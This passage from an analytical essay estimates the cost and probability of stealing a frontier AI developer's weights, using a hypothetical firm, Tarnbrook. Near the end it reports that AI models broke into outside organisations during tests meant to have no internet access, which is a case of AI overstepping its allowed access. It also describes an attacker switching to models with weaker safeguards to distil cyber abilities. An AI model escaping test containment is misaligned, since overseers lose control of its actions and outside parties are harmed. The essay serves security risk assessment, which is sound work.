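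But distillation is getting harder. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's new measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though the company isn't sure the effect will last. The American agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. If these measures work, they make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. In congressional testimony in April 2026, Mahmood called Chinese methods of acquiring American AI "inherently escalatory", and expected them to involve the state's security services more heavily at the extreme. A developer that blocks distillation should therefore also strengthen the protection of its weights.

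### Hiring staff and using open-weight models

A company can also hire people who already know the methods. They can legally use their skills as long as they don't share their former employer's secrets, but this is hard to enforce when an insight can be passed on in a brief conversation. Ten researchers at an assumed $2 million each would cost $20 million a year. That is more than stealing Tarnbrook's weights would cost, but the researchers could also help build later models.

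Chinese companies have trouble attracting such people. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI also points out that many of the most important advances came from the organisations with the most computing power, so new staff wouldn't make up for a lack of chips.

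Open-weight models cost nothing to download and are only months behind the best commercial ones, so a surveillance vendor or a small state that wants an AI system for hacking can use one of those instead of stealing a model. For these attackers, paying $5 million to steal Tarnbrook's weights makes sense only if a few months' advantage is worth that much. The weights would be worth far more to a leading state, which might use them to find flaws in a rival's defences before anyone else could.

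Even a leading state has reason to be selective. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, banned his researchers from distilling other companies' models. The Information attributed the ban to fear of the White House, but a Chinese outlet paraphrased Zhang as saying that copying would at best narrow the gap and make it hard to overtake the Americans. The same objection applies to stolen weights. A state that wants to lead in AI needs people who can build the next model, and they can learn only a limited amount from a copy of Tarnbrook's current one.

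### Errors that change the answer

The $20 million that brokers advertise for a phone exploit is too high an estimate of the cost of getting into Tarnbrook. Using it puts the expected cost of a theft at $168 million, which only a top-priority state operation would seem able to afford. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's code for a tiny fraction of that. They didn't get any weights, but an estimate that puts even their kind of access beyond a small team must be wrong.

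Treating attempts as independent usually overstates how much persistence helps. Tarnbrook's 0.12 could mean that there is a one-in-four chance that the network has a weakness the attacker can use, and that each attempt then works 48 per cent of the time. One attempt still has a 12 per cent chance of success, but five have only a 24 per cent chance instead of 47, because an attacker who has picked the wrong method keeps failing for the same reason. Tarnbrook may also learn from each failed attempt. An estimate is suspect if it approaches certainty only because the attacker keeps trying, such as the 99 per cent for an OC4 attacker who makes 33 attempts. That would take an attempt every 11 days for a year, and a developer with working detection should notice at least some of them.

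An assessor who considers only exploits would say that halving the attacker's chance of getting into the network raises the cost from $10 million to $20 million, even though the attacker could still use the insider for $5 million. A sign of this error is an estimate that rises with every defensive purchase while the routes attackers actually use stay open. Attackers do compare routes. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because their safeguards seemed weaker.

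The probability of a theft depends on the attacker's intent as well as its ability. An OC4 attacker that spends $10 million has a 64 per cent chance of stealing Tarnbrook's weights. If we assume a one-in-four chance that it tries this year, the probability of a theft is 16 per cent. An estimate that leaves out intent stays the same when the target becomes more valuable. On Lohn's argument, Anthropic's announcement of a model that China couldn't test for itself gave China's hackers a new reason to attack, even though their ability hadn't changed.

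The hardest error to notice is counting undetected intrusions as none. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) reports that, from April 2026, Anthropic's own models broke into outside organisations during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic discovered this only in July, when it checked its records after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. For about three months, the known number of such break-ins was zero. This error usually comes to light when someone looks for missed intrusions.

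If Tarnbrook has found no intrusions, its assessor should ask what share of intrusions it would have detected. If the company had a 30 per cent chance of detecting each one, it would miss all five of five intrusions about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). It could test the 30 per cent figure by hiring a team to break in without warning its security staff, and counting how many attempts the staff notice.
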